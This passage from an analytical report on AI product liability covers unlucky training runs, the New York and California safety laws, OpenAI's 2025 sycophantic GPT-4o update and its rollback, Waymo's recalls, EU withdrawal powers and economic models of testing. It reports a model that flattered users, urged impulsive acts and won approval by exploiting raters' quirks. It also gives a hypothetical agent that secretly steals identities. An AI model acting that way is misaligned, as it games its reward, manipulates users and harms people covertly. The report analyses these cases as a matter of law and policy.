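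A developer that tested one sibling and released another could violate a different provision. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publishing the tested model's results could mislead readers about the released one. The developer would have a defence if it had acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Because siblings can differ so much, testing the exact weights it meant to release would be safer.

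An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have helped injured families more. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Developers had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. A family's expert could then have repeated the tests and checked whether the failure rate was as low as the developer had said. The final law repealed that version and requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redacted it from a published document. California has the same five-year rule.

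Under New York's law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promised 30,000 tests and ran 3,000 could face a penalty if the promise concerned a catastrophic risk. The penalties also give developers a reason not to promise exact numbers. Private citizens can't sue under the law, but it doesn't affect their other legal remedies.

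Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This rule would rarely help the family of a chatbot user. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. Harm to a hundred users in separate conversations over a month would probably not meet that definition.

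## Withdrawing a model after release

Even thorough testing misses some dangerous models, so a developer may discover the problem only after release. The developer can then leave the model running, restrict it, warn users or replace it. OpenAI faced that decision with a chatbot in 2025, and the robotaxi company Waymo has faced it repeatedly with driving software.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

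OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed. The company updates its models by repeating post-training with adjustments, which this time were meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself before OpenAI combined them.

One change added a reward to reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model can win approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge it, without giving better answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

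The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went by the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

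By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception, block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, offer some models to volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of each update.

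### Chance, design or poor testing?

If the new mix of rewards favoured flattery, as OpenAI said, other runs of the same recipe would probably have produced sycophantic models too. Chance also had less opportunity to affect the result than in a complete training run, because OpenAI repeated only post-training. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, post-training contributed less variation than pretraining, but their models did not go through reinforcement learning, which adds random variation of its own.

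OpenAI did not publish a comparison with other runs of the same recipe, so bad luck may have made the update worse than what the recipe usually produces. To find out, the company could repeat the post-training several times with the thumbs-up reward and several times without it.

A manufacturing claim would have to rely on what OpenAI said it intended. Its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but Geistfeld's objection to treating goals as the design applies here too. A design claim looks much stronger, because OpenAI had already trained and used an alternative, the previous version, and restored it within days. That version came from a different recipe, so it counts as an alternative design even if a court decides that the recipe is the design, whereas a sibling from the same recipe would not.

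Good evidence would also support a negligence claim. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the release process included no test for it, and testers had expressed doubts. Most plausibly, the recipe was flawed and better testing would have exposed the flaw.

The previous version was safer in this respect, but not necessarily safe. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, so his parents' lawsuit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

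### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's driverless cars run on software that depends heavily on machine learning. In August 2025 the company released an update with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. The software already had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

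Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The first known incident happened on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. On December 2, after finishing the repair, it decided to conduct a formal recall. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

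In a letter that NHTSA published, the school district in Austin, Texas, said it had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have received the update yet.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known violations happened after the repair. The rate may still have fallen sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period since then is about six times as long, so the count alone doesn't prove that the repair failed. St-Pierre's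 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Waymo recalled its software at least four more times in 2026. It described the first two recalls in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the vehicle count for the latest two.

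| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on before a bus had turned off its lights | Software update |
| Flooding, April 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed but didn't stop for deep water on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars could drive, from the day of the incident |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
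| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No freeway driving; software remedy unfinished |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars could respond wrongly to officers directing traffic | Software update, completed before the recall |

Waymo's freeway recalls are the most discouraging. The company restricted freeway driving in May after seven cars entered lanes under construction in one day. It began resuming freeway trips on June 25 with new software meant to recognise construction zones better. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents. California then barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. The new incidents may have had a different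 cause, and Waymo was running more cars by then, but the June update had not made freeway driving safe enough.

In the first three filings, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Nobody had to decide whether it was a manufacturing or a design defect, because federal vehicle safety law defines "defect" to include defects in "performance, construction, a component, or material". A recall law for AI could likewise cover dangerous models whether or not chance made them dangerous.

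### Warnings and recalls in American law

Ordinary product law is less demanding than vehicle safety law. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn people about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions must be met:

- The product creates a substantial risk of harm, and the seller is aware of it or ought to be.
- The seller can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know about the risk.
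- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Section 11, on recalls, is much narrower. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if the government, acting under a statute or regulation, specifically ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily. Even then, the plaintiff must show that the seller carried out the recall unreasonably. The official comment explains that products tend to become safer over time, and makers would face enormous costs if every improvement obliged them to recall older units. It adds that government agencies are better placed than courts to gather the data needed to decide on a recall.

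Some states let a manufacturer be held liable for failing to recall a product even without a government order. California's model jury instruction on recalls, for example, lets a jury find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling a dangerous product if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled it.

These rules matter most to the family in the hypothetical case if their other claims fail. If a court treats the unlucky run as a manufacturing defect, the developer is liable for every death the defect caused, whether or not it should have withdrawn the model. If the court instead finds that no reasonable alternative design existed and that the developer tested carefully, the developer isn't liable for releasing the model. But once the developer learns that the model causes about 100 harms a month, it can't blame bad luck in training for its decision to keep the model running.

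The term "recall" is misleading for a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own computers). A bottler that discovers a bad batch has to track down bottles it has already sold, whereas a chatbot developer still has the weights and supplies new answers in every conversation. A family could argue that keeping the model online is like shipping more bottles from a batch the bottler knows is bad. If the court agreed, section 11 wouldn't protect the developer, because the family's claim would be about answers the developer supplied after it knew of the danger.

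The reasons behind section 11 are also weaker for AI models. OpenAI replaced its model for hundreds of millions of users in about a day, without anyone having to bring a product to a dealer. The developer, rather than an agency, has most of the data about how the model behaves. And the frontier-model laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) rely on disclosure and penalties, so a government recall order might never come.

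Section 10 is still useful after a developer has replaced the model, because restoring an older version does nothing for someone whom the withdrawn one has already persuaded to stop taking medication. The developer may be able to identify such people from its records and write to them, although searching private conversations raises privacy concerns. A warning issued before the replacement would help deployers, who can switch to another model, much more than it would help a suicidal user.

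### Withdrawal under European law

The European Union has had a more direct power since August 2026, when the European Commission became able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission can also ask for safety measures if its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. It may hold talks with the provider before making a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

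Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request to withdraw a model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to have the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions refer to AI systems and not to models, but disabling is a natural description of what a developer does when it switches off a hosted model.

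The Commission wouldn't need to know whether the model came from an unlucky run. It might hesitate to act over about 100 harms a month, because much of the Act's supervision of these models concerns systemic risk, although the clause on withdrawal doesn't mention systemic risk. Article 93 doesn't compensate anyone, so a family seeking compensation would use Europe's new product liability directive. Under the directive, a developer that still controls a model remains responsible for it, including for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

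Withdrawing a model may also affect later lawsuits. The directive requires courts to consider a recall when they decide whether a product was defective. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury as proof of a defect, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. California's equivalent rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. A developer facing a lawsuit there might worry that a quick rollback would help the plaintiff, but anyone harmed because the model stayed online would have better evidence of negligence.

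### What each week of delay costs

The hypothetical unlucky model causes about 100 harms in a 30-day month, or about 23 a week. A typical model causes about one every four weeks. The table applies some real response times to the unlucky model.

| Delay | Example | Harms from the unlucky model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | OpenAI's switch back to the earlier GPT-4o | 3 |
| 4 days | The period from the full release of the GPT-4o update to the end of the rollback | 13 |
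| 56 days | The period from Waymo's first known school-bus incident to the last car's update | 187 |
| 12 weeks | A hypothetical wait for a new training run | 280 |

A developer may take longer to notice the problem than to solve it. Suppose it hears about one in ten harms, and reports arrive independently. It would expect 2.3 reports in the first week from an unlucky model and 0.023 from a typical one. The chance that the run was unlucky is 10 percent before any reports, about 52 percent after one report in the first week, and about 99 percent after two. An unlucky model has about a 68 percent chance of producing at least two reports that week.

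The developer should therefore investigate the first report at once, without waiting for a pattern. It can replay the conversation and run thousands of variations within hours. A developer that learns of harms only from lawsuits would react far too late. The Raines sued more than four months after their son's death, and the unlucky model would cause about 400 harms in four months.

Fast withdrawal also gives developers an argument for testing less before release. Running 30,000 tests lowers the expected harms from 10.9 a month to 1.6, a reduction of about 2.2 a week. If the developer could always spot and replace an unlucky model within a week, skipping those tests would cause only about 2.2 extra harms per release on average. At $100 each, the tests would then cost about $1.4 million per harm prevented, compared with about $27,000 if a bad model stayed in service for a year. At $1 each,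 they would cost about $14,000 per harm prevented even if the developer always replaced a bad model within a week, so a jury could still expect the developer to run the tests. The argument also depends on someone reporting the harm quickly, and families may not find out about a private conversation for months.

### What should replace the model?

A new training run might also be unlucky, so the developer should test the replacement model too. Suppose 30,000 tests take a week and the bad model stays online during that time. Waiting would cause about 21 more harms than releasing the replacement untested, but the tests would prevent about 112 over the following year, assuming nobody would otherwise notice a bad replacement.

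The developer can avoid most of those 21 harms by restoring the previous version while it tests the new one. No test before release can match the record of a model that has already handled millions of crisis conversations. But the developer must have kept the old weights. It probably can't recreate them if they were deleted, because reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a model.

Returning to an older model may harm people who rely on the newer one. A business may have written instructions for the newer model or checked its answers for medical or legal work. If the older model handles those tasks differently, the business must repeat its tests, perhaps on a day's notice. Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

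These drawbacks can justify a narrower remedy. When Waymo found a problem with flooding, it kept its cars away from faster roads at times and in places where flooding was likely, rather than taking every car off the road. The chatbot developer could leave the new model available for coding and send crisis conversations to the old one, which would barely affect businesses that use the model for other work. If the developer's software recognised 95 percent of crisis conversations, and the old model was as safe as a typical one, the expected harms would fall from 100 a month to about 6 (5 from conversations the software missed and about 1 from the old model).

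The developer would find it hard to justify doing nothing while it trained a better model. Waiting 12 weeks would cause about 280 harms, and sending crisis conversations to the old version would prevent more than 260 of them.

### Open weights

None of these remedies works well if the weights have been published for anyone to download. The developer can remove the download, publish a corrected model and announce the danger, but copies already on other people's computers will keep working. Some users will have fine-tuned their copies, and those versions may still have the weakness.

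Sections 10 and 11 suit this case better, because the product has left the developer's hands. The duty to warn becomes more important as recall becomes less practical. A download site may have contact details for registered users, so the developer may be able to reach some deployers directly. The developer can't easily reach people who got the weights from someone else, or the customers of a deployer that ignores the warning. Under section 10, the developer would have to warn those it could identify and reach, if the other conditions were met.

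The European Commission could ask the developer to stop offering the weights, but the developer couldn't disable copies on other people's computers. The developer can offer an update but can't make anyone install it, and it is uncertain how long it would remain in control for the purposes of the product liability directive.

Publishing the weights lets deployers keep using a version they have tested, even if the developer wants to retire it. It also lets independent researchers examine the model, and an injured family's expert could test the exact weights without a court order. If a researcher finds a flaw early, a responsible deployer can switch models before its users get hurt.

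But the developer can't count on every deployer to do so. If people used an unlucky open model for a million crisis conversations a month, it would cause about 2,400 harms in two years, while a hosted model with the same usage that the developer withdrew after a week would cause about 23. A test that stops the bad model before release therefore prevents about a hundred times as much harm when the weights are open, so a jury could expect the developer to test much more before publishing them.

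## Who should bear the loss: economic arguments

Even a developer that tests thoroughly will sometimes release a model from an unlucky training run, and somebody must bear the cost of any injuries it causes. Economists usually set fairness aside and look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

### The same care under different rules

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains the standard model. An injurer spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that costs the victim h. The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible:

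x + p(x)h

For the hypothetical chatbot, x is the cost of testing, and the expected number of harms replaces the probability. Suppose each test costs $100 and the average harm costs its victim $500,000.

| Tests before release | Cost of tests | Expected harms in a year | Cost of harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 131 | $65.4 million | $65.4 million |
| 3,000 | $0.3 million | 103 | $51.3 million | $51.6 million |
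| 30,000 | $3 million | 19 | $9.4 million | $12.4 million |
| 100,000, rejecting at three failures | $10 million | 12 | $6.2 million | $16.2 million |

Of these options, 30,000 tests cost the least overall, even after adding the $100 million training run needed to replace each model that fails.

Under strict liability for every harm, the developer pays for both the tests and the injuries, so it minimizes the same total and runs 30,000 tests. Under negligence, suppose the court regards 30,000 tests as reasonable care. A developer that runs them pays $3 million and owes nothing for the harms that still occur, so it would gain nothing by running more. If it ran only 3,000, it would save $2.7 million but expect to pay $51.3 million in compensation.

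Treating an unlucky run as a manufacturing defect falls between these two rules. After 30,000 tests, the developer can expect about 7 harms a year from unlucky models and 12 from typical ones. It would be strictly liable only for the 7 from unlucky models.

| Rule | Tests run | Cost of tests | Compensation the developer pays | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every harm | 30,000 | $3 million | $9.4 million | $0 |
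| Strict liability for unlucky runs only | 30,000 | $3 million | $3.4 million | $6.0 million |
| Negligence | 30,000 | $3 million | $0 | $9.4 million |

Making the developer liable only for harm from unlucky runs gives it as much reason to test as making it liable for every harm, because the tests catch unlucky runs and barely affect the harm a typical model does. But this narrower liability gives the developer no reason to make typical models safer. That incentive would have to come from design claims.

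### How many models to release

The rules differ more in how much risky activity they lead to. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of driving. Careful drivers who are liable only for negligence can ignore the risk that remains, so they may go out on a whim. Drivers who must pay for every accident make only the trips that are worth the risk. For businesses, the effect works through prices. If taxi companies don't pay for the accidents that careful driving can't prevent, fares are too low and people take taxis too often.

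Suppose the developer could release up to five chatbots, each from its own training run and with its own users. Before paying for tests and compensation, it would earn $30 million a year from the first, $20 million from the second, $10 million from the third, $5 million from the fourth and $2 million from the fifth. If those sums also measure the chatbots' value to society, only the first two are worth releasing, because each chatbot costs $12.4 million in tests and injuries.

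| Rule | Developer's expected cost per chatbot | Chatbots released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every harm | $12.4 million | 2 |
| Strict liability for unlucky runs only | $6.4 million | 3 |
| Negligence | $3 million | 4 |

The third and fourth chatbots would together cost society about $10 million more than they were worth.

This reasoning applies most clearly to strangers. Shavell finds that customers who know a product's risks buy the right amount even under negligence, because they treat the risks as part of its price. Those who underestimate the risks buy too much. Strict liability corrects this by raising the price, but not fully when money can't compensate for the injury, as with death.

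Strict liability can also make victims less likely to avoid danger. Pedestrians who know that drivers will always compensate them may walk too much along busy roads, even if they cross carefully. This matters little when a deluded chatbot user attacks a stranger, since the stranger can do almost nothing to prevent the attack. It matters more when the victim is a company that could check the chatbot's work or use it less.

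Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects that courts applying negligence law won't consider whether a company should have released a model at all. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects them to check only whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques.

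Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can treat the release itself as careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That rule would cover a developer that knew it had a bad run. It would help less with the third and fourth chatbots, which are useful and thoroughly tested. To find their release negligent, a jury would have to weigh all of each chatbot's benefits against its remaining danger.

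### What a court can find out

We have assumed so far that the court knows exactly how many tests were reasonable. Shavell points out that under strict liability the court only needs to observe the harm, while under negligence it must also know how much care the injurer took and how much would have been best.

A court's mistake about the best level of testing can be expensive. If the court accepted an industry custom of 3,000 tests, the developer would stop there, and the total cost would rise from $12.4 million to $51.6 million. If the court demanded 100,000 tests, the developer would comply, because $10 million is less than the $12.4 million it could expect to pay if it ran 30,000 and the court found it negligent. The total cost would then be $16.2 million. In this example, the low standard adds about ten times as much to the total cost as the high one.

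Courts can't observe some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A developer's records show how many tests it ran, but a court would find it much harder to tell whether the testers looked for the conversations in which the model was most likely to fail. Strict liability still encourages that effort, because the developer saves money whenever it prevents a harm.

Strict liability limited to unlucky runs loses much of this advantage. The court would no longer have to judge the developer's care, but it would have to decide whether the model was worse than its siblings. The usual saving in legal costs might also be lost. Shavell expects strict liability to bring more cases than negligence, but cheaper ones that settle more easily. Comparing a model with its siblings would require experts and records in every case that didn't settle.

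### Do markets and regulators already do the job?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. It can make products safer, make prices reflect risk and compensate victims. But companies already lose customers when their products hurt people, regulators already require many safety measures, and many victims already have insurance, so only the benefits liability adds to these should count in its favour. For the few widely sold products that researchers had studied, liability had not measurably improved safety.

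These benefits must be weighed against legal expenses, which average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, using strict liability to move $9.4 million to the chatbot's victims would cost at least another $9.4 million. The developer would still run the same 30,000 tests as under a perfectly working negligence rule. The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on the negligence rule working badly, or on the need to discourage some releases.

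Market pressure works best on faults that people notice. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, without a court order. But users can't tell whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of 10,000 crisis conversations or 1 of 1,000,000. Shavell describes restaurant customers who know the average risk of food poisoning but not the risk at each restaurant. A restaurant can't charge more for its meals if it spends more on hygiene, so none spends more. A developer that trains a new model because the first run was unlucky has the same problem. The safety laws in California and New York don't solve this problem, since they deal with catastrophes.

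Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability when a company harms people who aren't its customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because they can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. Weil makes the same argument about people injured by AI systems they have never used.

### Benefits to other people

Strict liability can also stop releases that society would want. Suppose the third chatbot earns the developer $10 million and gives other people $5 million of benefit that they don't pay for. Its total benefit of $15 million exceeds its $12.4 million cost, but a developer strictly liable for every harm would not release it, because the developer would receive only $10 million.

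Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection because general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep strict liability and subsidize activities with such benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer trains the model to behave. Even with a generous subsidy, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine would train the model to refuse too many legitimate questions.

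The objection is much weaker if liability covers only unlucky runs, because a typical run of the same training process would have produced an equally useful model. Ramakrishnan accepts that limiting strict liability to egregious malfunctions might largely avoid the problem.

### Many claims at once

Under strict liability for every harm, the developer expects to pay $9.4 million a year in compensation, but it would never pay close to that in any year. After 30,000 tests, it has about a 99.4 percent chance of paying $6 million and a 0.6 percent chance of paying $600 million. The bottler described earlier also injures about 1,200 people a year, but its total usually varies by only a few percent because each bad bottle is a separate accident.

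Insurers rely on averaging many independent losses. There are few large developers, so an insurer can't offset one bad run against hundreds of good ones. Insuring deployers doesn't help if they all use the same model, because all their policies would then depend on a single training run.

Insurance can still leave the developer with reasons to be careful. Shavell explains that an insurer will charge less for better precautions if it can observe them, and will typically leave part of the loss with the policyholder if it can't. A developer's insurer could ask for test results and comparisons between runs before setting a price, and would probably understand them better than a jury would.

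But cover may be hard to get. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Under the broadest, a general business policy doesn't cover bodily injury arising from generative AI. Ramakrishnan adds that a model with so many possible uses is difficult to insure. Ramakrishnan also notes that courts have refused to make manufacturers of sound components liable for other companies' defective products, partly because nobody could insure against such open-ended risks.

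Without insurance, a bad run could bankrupt the developer, so it may test less under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a start-up with only $30 million to lose develops the chatbot. Under strict liability, an unlucky run would cost it $30 million instead of $600 million. It would expect to pay about $8.1 million for tests and compensation if it ran 3,000 tests and $9.1 million if it ran 30,000, so it would stop at 3,000. Under negligence, it would run all 30,000, because spending $3 million on tests would free it from liability.

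Ramakrishnan gives a larger example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

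Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan writes that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive programme. On these figures, the incentive is large enough to make it adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk losing everything, at an expected cost of $60 million. Neither rule leads the developer to choose the comprehensive programme, which supports Ramakrishnan's conclusion that outside regulators must have the power to check developers' precautions before anyone gets hurt.

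A developer may also take more risks after it has caused a disaster. If it expects to lose everything when the lawsuits end, it may gamble on activities that could earn enough to save it. An unlucky model that brings in a lot of money would be a tempting gamble.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil offers a different answer to the problem that bankruptcy limits what a developer can pay. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, its developer would also pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster. Weil imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, where some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation, because the deception suggests that such a system might do something far more destructive.

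This works only if small harms are much more common than disasters. With 1,000 small harms for every disaster, the damages could reflect a disaster up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only 10, the damages probably couldn't deter the worst risks, and Weil would then consider requiring official approval before release.

The proposal also depends on a link between the small harm and the large one. Weil acknowledges that developers might eliminate the small harms that serve as warnings without making a disaster much less likely, and would therefore base punitive damages on how far precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. That condition is difficult to apply to an unlucky run. If the developer tests for encouragement of self-harm and retrains when a model fails, it may remove that fault but learn nothing about a dangerous tendency that appears only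 when a model works as an autonomous agent. The case for punitive damages would be stronger if the developer hadn't compared its runs or tested them for serious dangers of any kind.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also proposes requiring liability insurance for advanced systems and paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay what the developer owes, if insurers were willing to sell it. But it might not cover punitive damages, because some American jurisdictions forbid insuring against them, as Shavell noted in 2005.

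In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. One reason, which Weil develops in the later article, is that legislators must agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible safety rules, while liability adjusts to the harm that actually happens. Liability has that advantage for a chatbot that causes 100 harms a month, but it is much less useful for a disaster that no company could pay for.

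### Reasons not to look for faults

When a developer investigates its models, plaintiffs can use the results to prove that a model caused an injury, or to argue for punitive damages because the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan worries about this more for AI than for most products, because AI companies have much of the expertise needed to discover what their models might do.

Under strict liability, a developer still has reason to test a model before release, because tests can save it more in compensation than they cost, as in the numerical example. It has less reason to investigate after release, when learning that the model has already hurt people may mainly help those people sue. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes such evidence of causation more damaging, whereas under negligence a developer can point to its investigation as proof of care.

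Treating unlucky runs as manufacturing defects would also discourage developers from training sibling models and keeping records of them, because a family suing the developer could use them for the comparison it needs. Courts could counter this by accepting estimates from smaller models and by assuming that any missing records the developer should have kept would have counted against it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone and didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or didn't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers might be personally liable for failing to hire evaluators. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would fully offset the incentive to avoid finding out about harms, and favors a law requiring developers to investigate.

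### Dividing the duties

Several companies may have contributed to the model that gave a harmful answer. Under the economic approach, each duty falls to the company that can perform it most cheaply, which depends on what each company can see and control.

| Party | Can it compare sibling runs? | Can it test in the setting of use? | Can it switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, for its own training | Only in part | Yes, if it hosts the model |
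| Firm that fine-tunes | Yes, for its own fine-tuning | Often in part | Yes, for copies it runs |
| Deployer | No, unless it also trains | Yes | Yes, in its own service |
| User | No | Hardly | No, but can stop using it |

The developer should bear the loss from its own unlucky training runs, because only the developer can compare runs or decide to train again. It should also tell deployers when the weights change, because otherwise they can't know when to repeat their tests.

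A firm that fine-tunes the model has the same advantage with its own copies. It can often train several with different seeds at modest cost, as Fraser and colleagues did. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and gives a patient the wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable, but the original developer shouldn't be unless it had reason to expect such carelessness.

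The deployer knows its customers and can test the whole service, including its instructions and filters. A company that offers a chatbot to people in crisis should test it in long conversations with simulated users in crisis, even if the developer has already tested the model in general use. The company should also be ready to suspend the chatbot when complaints arrive. If it keeps the model running after learning that the model is dangerous, it should share the loss, even if the fault came from the developer's training run.

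Users should be responsible mainly for harm they intend or could reasonably foresee. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, takes this approach. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the developer. They would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

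That order suits an unlucky run of the developer's own training, which users and deployers cannot foresee. It fits less well if the bad luck occurred when another firm fine-tuned the model. The developer could then have to pay for harm caused by a copy it had never seen, although it could argue that the firm should have known that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

Abraham and Sharkey would go further and vary the liability rule itself. They observe that tort law has moved over centuries from many different rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care, and argue that AI needs varied rules again. Strict liability for unlucky runs makes most sense for chatbots used by vulnerable people, who can't judge the risk, and for injuries to strangers. Negligence may be enough for a coding assistant whose business customers test its work and can negotiate over who pays. Abraham and Sharkey would also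 consider whether insurance is available when deciding how much liability is reasonable.

A developer might use a contract to shift the loss to the deployer by requiring an indemnity, which is a promise to cover any compensation the developer owes to injured users. In the numerical example, this would remove the developer's own financial reason to test. A deployer that understood the risk would insist on the tests, since $3 million of testing would save it an expected $56 million in compensation. A deployer that didn't understand the risk might sign without requiring tests and learn of the risk only after users were injured.

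A deployer that can't see the developer's runs should ask for a guaranteed maximum failure rate, the test results that support it, and compensation if the model fails more often. Shavell notes that customers who realize they don't know a product's risk may demand such a guarantee, which gives the seller a reason to reduce the risk. Individual chatbot users can rarely negotiate one, and few read the terms they accept.

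An indemnity agreement between two companies doesn't stop an injured third party from suing either of them if the law makes it liable. The indemnity also covers only as much as the company that gives it can pay. If a small deployer promises to cover $600 million of claims but has only $30 million, the developer or the victims will bear most of the loss.
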